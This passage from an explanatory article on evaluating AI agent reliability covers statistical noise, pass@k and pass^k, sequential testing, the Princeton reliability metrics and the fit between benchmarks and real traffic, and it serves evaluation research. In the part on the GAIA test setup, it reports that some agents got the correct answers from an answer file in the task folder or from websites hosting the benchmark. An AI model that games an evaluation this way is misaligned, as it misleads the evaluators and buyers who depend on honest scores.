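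Part of that disagreement is chance, which repeated runs can average out. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969 tasks when there is no run-to-run noise and the models' scores on each task have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference in that calculation should be 1/12, not 1/9, which brings the answer down to about 727 tasks. Scores from two versions of one agent will often be more strongly correlated, which would reduce the number further.

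Bjarnason and colleagues measured the noise directly with 60,000 runs on the 500 coding problems of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures, and ran the whole benchmark ten times for every combination. The highest and lowest of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination. A developer who ran the benchmark once before an update and once after could easily see a three-point gain even if the update had no effect.

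The ten scores typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With that much noise, detecting a three-point change takes about four full benchmark runs, or 2,000 attempts, per version. This is fewer than 4,300 because both versions are tested on the same 500 problems, and the conclusion applies only to those problems.

Other agents vary more from run to run. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested agents on four tasks, including estimating redshift, a measurement in astronomy. In 42% of the combinations of task and agent configuration, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. With failed runs included, configuration explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from differences between runs of the same configuration. Averaging five runs would raise the share explained by configuration to about 76%.

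### Pass@k and pass^k

When a tester runs each task several times, two measures show how the successes are distributed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers were already using pass@k for code, where a program can try several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where every customer needs a correct result the first time.

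For a task with c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If the refund agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, there are 120 ways to choose three of them, and 56 of those contain only successes. Pass^3 is therefore 56/120, or 0.47. Pass@3 is 1, because only two runs failed and any three must include a success.

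A simpler estimate of pass^3 is (8/10)³, or 0.51. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this kind of estimate is too high on average. Chance makes the measured success rate too high in some tests and too low in others, and an overestimate raises the cube more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

The tester calculates these figures for each task and then averages them. The order matters, because two agents with the same success rate can have very different values:

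| | Success rate | Pass^8 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 0.43 | Almost 1 |
| Always solves 90% of tasks and never the rest | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first agent can handle every request, but nobody knows when it will fail. The second is easier to manage because once the shop finds out which requests the agent can't handle, it can send those to a person.

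Real agents fall in between. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had a pass^20 of 47.5%, meaning it succeeded in all 20 runs on 241 of the 507 tasks. Its overall success rate was 66.5%, and if it had the same chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%. Kimi-K3's success rate was only nine points lower (57.4%), but its pass^20 was 17.6%. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs but only 10.9% every time.

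These figures are still estimates. A task that an agent has solved 20 times out of 20 could have a true failure rate of up to 14%, according to the zero-failure bound. A string of failures is equally inconclusive. Seeing all the results still helps. In *SaaS-Bench*, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score on an expense-claim task, 0.80, but Qwen's scores varied so much across three runs that its best result wasn't reproducible.

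The two measures can also show what an update has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on this kind of task. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in each of the five business areas, but pass@5 and pass@20 showed no statistically significant change. The training seems to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

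### A conversation of ten messages

Small error rates add up over a conversation. AgentStatus has a calculator on its home page that shows how, starting with an agent that gets 94% of its messages right. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten messages in a conversation are right is:

0.94¹⁰ = 54%

AgentStatus adds that errors in real conversations tend to come together, because an agent that has begun to invent things often continues, and concludes that the real figure is lower than 54%. If 94% of all messages are right, the opposite is true. In 100 conversations of ten messages each, 60 messages are wrong:

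- If each error is in a different conversation, 60 conversations contain an error and 40% are clean.
- If the errors are independent, 54% are clean.
- If all the errors are packed into six conversations, 94% are clean.

As with slow model calls, bunching means fewer conversations are affected, but those conversations are much worse, which may matter more to the shop.

AgentStatus could be right if the 94% comes from tests of single messages and the agent does worse in longer conversations. But the share of clean conversations drops below 54% only if messages become less reliable before the first error, perhaps because the agent has more history to keep track of. For example, if the chance of a right message starts at 94% and falls by one point each time, to 85% on the tenth message, only 33% of conversations are clean. If the chance stays at 94% for as long as all the earlier messages were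 right, 54% are clean, even if the agent tends to keep making errors after the first one, because a conversation with one error has already failed.

A tester can avoid these assumptions by grading whole conversations. In that case 50 conversations count as 50 observations, not 500.

The same problem arises when a company multiplies the error rates of several agents. Suppose the shop has two agents check every refund, and each wrongly approves 10% of bad refunds. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad refunds get past both. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the two agents always make the same mistakes, 10% get through, the same as with one agent.

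### Testing with fewer runs

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. Checking 50 scenarios would then take about 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000–75,000 at $5–15 per run. Checking cheaper agents would cost far less, but few companies could afford to spend $25,000 or more after every change to a prompt.

One way to save money is to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Bhardwaj adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the refund agent used to succeed 90% of the time and the shop wants to know if the rate has fallen to 80%. The tester starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every run:

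- A success multiplies the score by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, because successes are slightly less likely if the agent has got worse.
- A failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.
- If the score reaches 18, the tester concludes that the agent has got worse.
- If it falls to about 0.105, the tester concludes that it hasn't.

These limits keep the chance of a false alarm to about 5% and the chance of missing a real drop to about 10%. Five failures in a row are enough to fail the agent, and 20 successes in a row to pass it. The test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test. If the tester runs out of money before reaching either limit, the result is "inconclusive", which Bhardwaj treats as a verdict alongside pass and fail.

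Bhardwaj reports that the method cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments. Savings that large are plausible for an agent that almost never fails, since it can pass after 20 runs, but not for one near the borderline. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 85% needs about 78 runs on average. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, also warns that comparing two similar models may take almost the full benchmark.

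The survey also stresses that stopping early requires a rule designed for it. A tester can't calculate an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stop when the result looks good, because ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. The tester also has to fix the margins in advance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point can vary between repeats of the same test, which makes results harder to reproduce.

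Evaluators can also stop adding runs once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for single questions and for groups of questions. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions and ten planned runs per question, it cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%, and the average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trials used exam questions and writing tasks rather than agents that act over many steps.

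The software runs for longer when the success rate is below 1%, as a safeguard against missing a rare but dangerous ability. But the shop's agent succeeds nearly every time, and the rare event is a refund to the wrong person. The safeguard would never apply by default, so the shop would have to score failures as 1 and successes as 0 to benefit from it.

*EarlyEval* (2026) shortens the runs instead of reducing their number. It uses the reference answer and records of other agents' attempts to predict from the first part of a run whether the agent will succeed, and stops the run once the outcome seems settled. This could save a lot on long tasks that go wrong early. But the prediction can be wrong, because an agent can do everything right until the last step and then refund $600 instead of $60. A tester would have to complete a sample of the runs to measure how often the predictions are wrong,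 as with a model judge.

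## What does reliability add to a success rate?

Even if the shop knows that its refund agent succeeds 90% of the time, it doesn't know whether a request that succeeded today would succeed tomorrow, or in different words. It also doesn't know whether the agent can detect its own mistakes, or how much damage they do. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton team behind the AI Agent Reliability Tracker, group these questions into four dimensions of reliability, which they measure with twelve metrics. They took the dimensions from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car safety, where a good average is not enough to get a system certified.

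| Dimension | Question about the refund agent | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same request get the same result, by the same steps, at the same cost? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources |
| Robustness | Does the agent still work if a tool fails, a data format changes or the customer uses other words? | Fault, environment, prompt |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence show which refunds are right? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
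| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how serious is it? | Compliance, harm severity |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Running the same request five times

Outcome consistency starts from p, the share of runs of a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Suppose the tester gives the refund agent four requests, five times each:

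| Request | Successes in five runs | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| Unworn shoes, 12 days old | 5 | 1.00 |
| Customer with two similar orders | 4 | 0.36 |
| Return with one item missing | 2 | 0.04 |
| Gift paid for with an expired card | 0 | 1.00 |

The success rate is 55% and the outcome consistency is 0.60. The expired-card request gets the highest possible consistency score because the agent fails it every time. This is deliberate, because failures that recur on the same requests are easier to manage than random ones. A high consistency score therefore doesn't show that an agent is good.

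A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that decides each refund by coin toss ought to score 0, but five tosses can't split evenly, and on average it scores 0.2. K runs raise the expected score of a task by 4p(1 − p)/K. A tester can remove this excess by replacing a score C with (K × C − 1)/(K − 1), which lowers the refund agent's 0.60 to 0.50. Princeton leaves the excess in, saying it wants to describe the runs it observed, not estimate a hypothetical population. The corrected figure is more useful to a buyer, who cares about future runs. The formula in Princeton's preprint also mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton has since fixed this, so the preprint's consistency figures aren't comparable with the current ones.

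Two more metrics compare the agent's steps across runs, one by the mix of actions and the other by their sequence. Suppose in one run the agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. In the next run it looks up the order before verifying the customer. The mix of actions is identical, so the mix score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of four steps, so the sequence score is 0.5. The sequence matters here because an agent that looks up an order before checking who is asking may reveal someone else's details.

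Resource consistency covers things like cost, time and the number of calls to the model:

resource consistency = exp(−average of standard deviation / mean)

If handling a refund costs 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 0.61. The researchers intend this metric for successful runs only, so that it measures erratic spending separately from failure.

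### Changed conditions and stated confidence

The three robustness metrics use the same ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

If rewording the requests lowers the refund agent's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its prompt robustness is 0.90. An agent that falls from 20% to 18% gets the same score, because the ratio measures only the share of its original accuracy that an agent keeps.

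For predictability, the tester asks the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it completed the task correctly. Calibration concerns whether these numbers are right on average. The tester groups runs by stated confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the success rate:

calibration = 1 − average gap, weighted by the number of runs in each group

Discrimination concerns whether the agent is more confident when it is right. The metric is AUROC, as in Advani's tests of model judges, and here it is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success got the higher confidence. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, but AUROC normally counts a tie as half, so that an agent with the same confidence every time scores 0.5. The Brier score combines both properties:

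Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Statisticians usually leave out the "1 −", so that lower is better.) Here are three agents that each handle ten refunds and get eight right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Always 99% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
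| 95% when right, 40% when wrong | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop decide which refunds to check. The third is less well calibrated, yet the shop could catch both mistakes by having a person review every refund for which the agent's confidence is below 50%. The shop would have to hold each payment until then, because in the Princeton test the agent reports its confidence only after finishing the task.

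Asking an agent how confident it is is a crude way to measure confidence. Rabanser and colleagues also considered inspecting the model's internal probabilities, training a separate predictor and using a second model as a judge. They chose self-assessment because companies that rent a frontier model usually can't see its internals, predictors need labelled data, and judges add cost and delay.

### Why safety stays out of the average

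The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety has a separate score:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of the violations)

The compliance metric is the share of runs without a violation. The harm metric is 1 minus the average severity, where a run's severity is that of its worst violation (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high).

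Suppose the refund agent scores 0.80 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.90 for robustness, and sends 1% of refunds to strangers. Its overall reliability is the average of the three scores, 0.83. If each misdirected refund has severity 1, its safety score is 0.99, and including safety in the average would raise overall reliability to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety separate and treat any drop in it as a violation of a hard constraint.

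The safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs also scores 0.99. A shop that wants to rule out payments to strangers needs a limit on that specific event.

GPT-4o acts as a judge and rates the severity of each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions label scores of 6 to 8 "high" and give exposed personal data as an example. But the metric counts those scores as medium, with a weight of 0.5, and gives full weight only to scores above 8. The harm scores therefore look better than they would if the metric followed the judge's labels. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may be unreliable and leave human validation to future work.

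### Fifteen models on 191 tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In late November 2026 the dashboard had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or any later model, so the findings cover models more than six months old.

The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. The researchers used one harness for each benchmark, and another harness might give different results. Under the protocol, agents attempt every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allows it. The researchers warn that testing at temperature zero may overstate how consistent an agent would be at a higher temperature.

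While preparing the final version, the team found that agents could access the GAIA answers. The folder holding each task's files also contained a file with the correct answer, and some agents visited websites that host the benchmark. The team blocked both routes. It also added a missing software component whose absence had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

The prompt robustness test used GPT-4o to rewrite each request in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The rewrites are supposed to keep the meaning, but one published example makes the task easier. The original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while the rewrite asks for the population of Paris.

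To test fault robustness, the test software made tool calls fail with probability 0.2, mostly through timeouts and server errors. According to the published pseudocode, the software then retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The agent sees an error on about 2% of its calls, which gives it a 19% chance of seeing at least one in a task with ten calls. Near-perfect scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent would cope with a failing payment system.

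### What the tests found

The scores below are for the 26 τ-bench tasks and come from four Princeton University pages: *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the *Provider* page for Google.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | April 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 | May 2026 |
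| Accuracy | 20.5% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Outcome consistency has risen much less than accuracy, but these scores rest on very little data. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% isn't possible with five complete runs of 26 tasks, because 103 successes out of 130 is 79.2% and 104 is 80.0%. It fits three runs per task (62 out of 78), as do the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. With three runs, a task scores 1 if the results agree and 1/9 if they split two to one. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.2 on 6, so their consistency differs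 by one task. Three runs also inflate the score more than five do. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.33 with three runs and less with five.

The agents were less consistent on GAIA, where they search the open web and can solve a problem in many ways. GPT-5.5 had an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its consistency in resource use there was 0.61, so the resources it used for the same question typically varied by about half their average.

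As questions got harder, each model's consistency usually rose or fell steadily, rather than being lowest at medium difficulty, where success and failure are about equally likely. Some models probably became more consistent because they failed the hardest questions every time. Costs became less predictable as questions got harder, and Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on hard questions.

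Most models scored close to 1 for handling faults and changed data formats. The clearest exception is GPT-5.2, which kept only 62% of its GAIA accuracy when tools failed. That drop is surprisingly large for so few faults, so something else may have contributed. Scores varied more between models when prompts were reworded. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00. Newer models generally did better, with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.88 compared with 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm on τ-bench because an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slight misreading on GAIA can lead an agent to run a different web search.

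Calibration has improved, especially in the Claude models, though most agents remain overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. On GAIA, the two Gemini 2.5 models scored 0.75 and 0.77, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.57. Over the same period, the Gemini models' accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 80%.

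Safety improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Rabanser and colleagues describe most of the violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's were a little worse than that suggests. Its harm score of 0.40 corresponds to an average severity of 0.60, which is above the weight for a medium violation.

### How much of the score is accuracy?

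A capable agent can behave erratically and a weak one can fail the same way every time, so neither capability nor reliability guarantees the other. Rabanser and colleagues call all four dimensions of reliability independent of raw capability, but some of the formulas tie the scores closely to accuracy.

An agent with overall success rate a can't score below (2a − 1)² on outcome consistency, because the average of several squared numbers is never below the square of the numbers' average. That minimum is 0 at a success rate of 50%, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The refund agent could reach 0.81 just by meeting its advertised 95%, even if its failures were completely random.

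Weak agents benefit as much as strong ones, because an agent that fails 95% of the time has the same minimum consistency score as one that succeeds 95% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku succeeds on 20.5% of τ-bench runs and GPT-5.5 fails on 20.5%, so both have a minimum of 0.35. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models' higher failure rates may explain at least part of this pattern.

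One way to allow for this is to measure how far a score lies between its minimum and 1. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 is 79% of the way and GPT-5.5 is 74%, which reverses their order. Their original scores differ by one task, so neither order means much, but there is no sign here that GPT-5.5 is more consistent than its accuracy would suggest.

Predictability is even more closely linked to success rate. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its success rate. Several models come close to this on τ-bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash has an accuracy of 59.0% and a Brier score of 0.60, and Gemini 3.5 Flash has 80.8% and 0.82. Nearly all of the apparent gain in predictability between them comes from higher accuracy, and discrimination stayed at about 0.5.

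Accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with the overall reliability score across the 15 models on the dashboard. Its correlation with predictability is 0.93, with consistency 0.54, and with robustness only 0.31. A buyer who already knows an agent's accuracy therefore learns fairly little from the overall score and more from the separate metrics.

The main finding, that reliability has improved only slightly in two years of rapid gains in accuracy, is harder to interpret because of how reliability is scored. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and most models already score above 0.9 on it, so that part has little room to rise. On τ-bench, accuracy rose from 60.3% for GPT-5.2 to 79.5% for GPT-5.5, while reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89. GPT-5.5 therefore closed about 48% of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy and about 40% of the gap to perfect reliability, so the two improved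 by similar proportions.

On GAIA, reliability's lag behind accuracy is harder to explain away. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 62.8%, closing 44% of the gap to 100%, while reliability closed only about a quarter of its gap to a perfect score. Consistency rose only from 0.59 to 0.61. Newer models are still inconsistent, as Li and colleagues found with Claude Opus 5.

### Would a better agent make these tests unnecessary?

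Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence every time, so some people conclude that developers should simply make agents more accurate and let reliability follow. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, just as a classifier that never errs can't be unfair to any group, but they reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

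Their reply is strongest for discrimination, whose minimum does not rise with accuracy. Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of 10,000 requests correctly, and the shop can have people check only 500 of them. If the agent is always less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, checking the 500 least confident cases finds all 500 failures. If its confidence never varies, checking 500 random cases finds about 25. This difference barely affects the overall score. An agent that always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.95, so even predicting every success and failure perfectly would add less than 0.02 to its overall reliability.

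GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash may be a real example of models with similar accuracy but different reliability. On τ-bench, their accuracy differs by about one point, but discrimination is 0.72 for GPT-5.5 and 0.52 for Gemini, which is barely better than guessing. Each model failed only about 15 times, so a larger test might shrink or reverse the gap in discrimination.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not much use, and an agent that can take several routes may get around an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Training an agent to be consistent could also discourage it from exploring and finding better strategies. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and recommend that users leave out or reweight metrics that conflict with their aims. The shop using the refund agent might insist on consistent outcomes and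 ignore the order of steps, apart from the identity check.

That flexibility makes sense inside one company but is riskier in a sales claim, because a vendor could choose the weights after seeing the results. A buyer should ask who set the weights and when, as with the exclusions from a resolution rate.

How much reliability an agent needs also depends on whether someone checks its work. If a programmer reviews every suggestion, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still save time. The refund agent has no reviewer, so its mistakes reach customers and their bank accounts.

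### Disagreement about the word itself

Engineers traditionally express reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The Princeton metrics don't estimate that probability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet estimate it properly for agents in general, because people disagree about what counts as a failure, users can ask for almost anything, and the surrounding software and data keep changing. They present their metrics as a working substitute while the field develops the definitions, and point out that software reliability engineering also began by counting defects before it had a mature theory.

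This argument is weaker for a single deployment than for agents in general. The shop knows its refund policy and which tools the agent uses, and it has records of what customers ask. It could define a failure as a refund that breaks the policy and estimate the failure rate over a month.

Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, keep the traditional definition but broaden the intended function to include the agent's reasoning. If the refund agent reaches the right amount by inventing a rule, they count that as a failure. If it lacks the information to decide and hands the customer to a person, they count that as a success. A τ-bench grader would typically pass the first case and fail the second, because it compares the final database with the answer key.

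Hsu and colleagues, whose Agent Reliability Profile is meant for banks, define reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within its intended limits. They also require adequate performance, but a high average can't make up for failing a minimum safety requirement. Under their scheme, the shop's claim is false if the agent has permission to pay new accounts, even if it never uses that permission. The Princeton tests could give the same agent high scores, because they grade only what it does.

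The reverse can happen too. Suppose an agent can only refund the original card, up to $200, and passes every doubtful case to a person. It completes 60% of requests, and which ones it completes varies from day to day. Hsu and colleagues could accept it as reliable if the shop had claimed no more than that, but its Princeton consistency score would be poor.

None of these definitions of agent reliability can be used to check the shop's claim of 99.9% availability. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave out availability because it depends mainly on the servers, not on how the agent behaves. An agent could therefore score 1.00 on all twelve of their metrics and still be regularly offline.

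## Do test results hold for the inputs real users send?

An agent's success rate depends on what people ask it to do. Suppose the refund agent handles 98% of routine requests correctly but only 70% of disputes, such as a claim that a parcel never arrived. If disputes make up 10% of the requests in a test, the agent scores:

0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 70% = 95%

If disputes make up 30% of the requests customers send, the agent gets only 90% of them all right (0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 70%). A vendor who advertises 95% would be reporting the test result honestly, but customers would see about twice as many mistakes as that figure implies.

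The mix of requests can also decide which of two agents scores higher. A rival that handles 94% of routine requests and 82% of disputes scores 93% on the test, below the first agent's 95%, but its 90.4% in live use beats the first agent's 89.6%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes this argument about leaderboards, where the gap between two models depends partly on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark contains.

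A benchmark's mix of task types can differ greatly from what a particular company's users send. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several benchmarks with 76,155 sessions in which one organisation's employees used OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. It measured total variation distance, the share of a benchmark's tasks that would have to switch to another type to match the real mix. The distance was 0.80 for SWE-bench and 1.00 for WebArena, which tests agents on websites and had no task types in common with the sessions. WebArena might still suit a company whose employees mostly use agents to browse the web.

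### Reweighting a score

A tester who knows the live mix can correct for it:

estimated live success rate = sum over kinds of request of (share of live requests × success rate in the test)

This correction lowers the refund agent's score from 95% to 90% without any new runs, but makes it less precise. If the test had 500 requests, 50 of them disputes, the standard error rises from 0.9 percentage points to 2.0, because 30% of the result now depends on only 50 requests. A tester who had known the live mix in advance could have included 150 disputes and reduced the standard error to 1.2 points.

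Reweighting can't correct for kinds of request that the test left out. If 5% of customers ask about gift cards and the test had no such requests, there is no success rate to multiply by 5%. The agent might get all of them right or none, so if it handles 89.6% of everything else correctly, its overall rate could be anywhere from 85.1% to 90.1%. A report should therefore give that range or note that the score excludes gift cards.

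The method also assumes that the agent does as well on live disputes as on test disputes. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show how this assumption can fail, using a conventional model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They first simulated subscribers actually listening less. When they reweighted the test data by activity, their estimate of the model's F1 score was off by an average of only 0.01.

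Next, they simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for half the subscribers. Many more people now seemed inactive, though their habits hadn't changed. Reweighting was off by 0.16, which was worse than assuming that nothing had happened (0.09). The shop could make the same mistake if its order lookup began to return nothing. Many customers with orders would appear in the log as having none, and results from test customers who really had none would be a poor guide to how the agent was treating these customers.

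### Where test requests come from

Logged requests are an obvious source of test inputs because customers sent them, but turning them into repeatable tests takes a lot of work. For each task, Lv and colleagues rebuilt the files and software the agent needed, rewrote the request so that it made sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. They started with 110,170 sessions and ended with 281 tasks.

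Much of that reduction was deliberate sampling, but some kinds of request were also more likely to drop out, including those that relied on private services, passwords or unstable websites, and those whose success was a matter of taste. The final tasks had nearly the same mix of types, conversation lengths and tool use as the original sessions, but that doesn't show they were equally hard. In the refund shop, a dispute that depends on the courier's tracking system would be harder to rebuild than a simple return, so a test made from logs could easily contain too few disputes, or only simple ones.

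A tester can also write scenarios from the operator's rules. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes a system that does this at Yellow.ai, a company that builds customer-service agents. A language model reads the plain-language requirements and writes the customer's messages, a list of things the agent must do, and invented tool replies. The tests cover normal requests, unusual tool results, tool failures and rules that the agent must follow exactly. The simplest agents had 23 tests on average and the most complex had 112.

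Written scenarios can cover events too rare to appear in a month of logs, such as a refund tool failing halfway through, but they miss anything that the requirements don't mention and the writer doesn't think of. The customer's messages in PRISM are also fixed in advance, so if the agent asks an unexpected question, the next message may not answer it.

Chaitanya and Gundakaram report that Yellow.ai achieved 99% "production reliability" across 35 agents over three weeks. This figure is the share of daily test runs in which every written scenario passed, so it does not measure how many real customers got the right result.

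Real users also write differently from the people who write tests. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) argues that SWE-bench Verified overestimates coding agents because most of its tasks come from formal bug reports, which are quite different from the requests developers type to a chat assistant. The paper studies how developers phrase those requests and rewrites the benchmark's tasks in that style. A similar change to the refund agent's tests might replace "I would like to return order 4417" with "shoes dont fit, how do i send back".

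### Variants that need no answer key

Testers can also find mistakes without an answer key by rewriting a request and comparing the results. AgentStatus uses this method, called metamorphic testing. For example, a tester could check that a customer who returns $60 shoes and a $40 belt gets the same total refund whether she asks for both in one conversation or in two.

Testers can put a lower limit on an agent's error rate by sending it pairs of differently worded requests that should get the same answer. If the answers differ in 120 of 1,000 pairs, at least 120 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, or 6%. The true rate could be much higher, because two matching answers can both be wrong. Some of those 120 pairs might also have differed if the tester had sent the same wording twice, so a tester who wants to measure the effect of wording has to send repeated, identical requests for comparison.

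The rule connecting the answers also has to be right. The shop allows refunds within 30 days, so changing the delivery date from 12 days ago to 20 shouldn't affect the refund, but changing it to 31 should.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses variants to measure how dependably models answer easy questions. The benchmark, from Google, tests models on single questions without tools, not deployed agents. Each of its 136 question families has an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The variants keep the logic of the original but not always its answer, so every question has its own answer key. The team audited 251 families and removed 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a variant that had changed the task.

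The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times in a row. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%).

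Some decline is inevitable when a model has to succeed 16 times to pass a family of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time, and would have passed only 49% of families (0.956¹⁶) if its errors had been spread evenly and independently. It passed 80.5% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. For each of the top 12 models, most families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions. A tester who picked one question at random from such a family would have missed the problem three times out of four. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but rarely failed the other three.

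Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from misreading images, for example by miscounting objects. More reasoning did little to fix this. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its stricter score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. A shop whose customers send photographs of damaged shoes would therefore learn little from a text-only test.

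Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. A person working alone with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so they aren't trivial for people either. Nobody measured how people do on repeats and variants.

### Simulated customers

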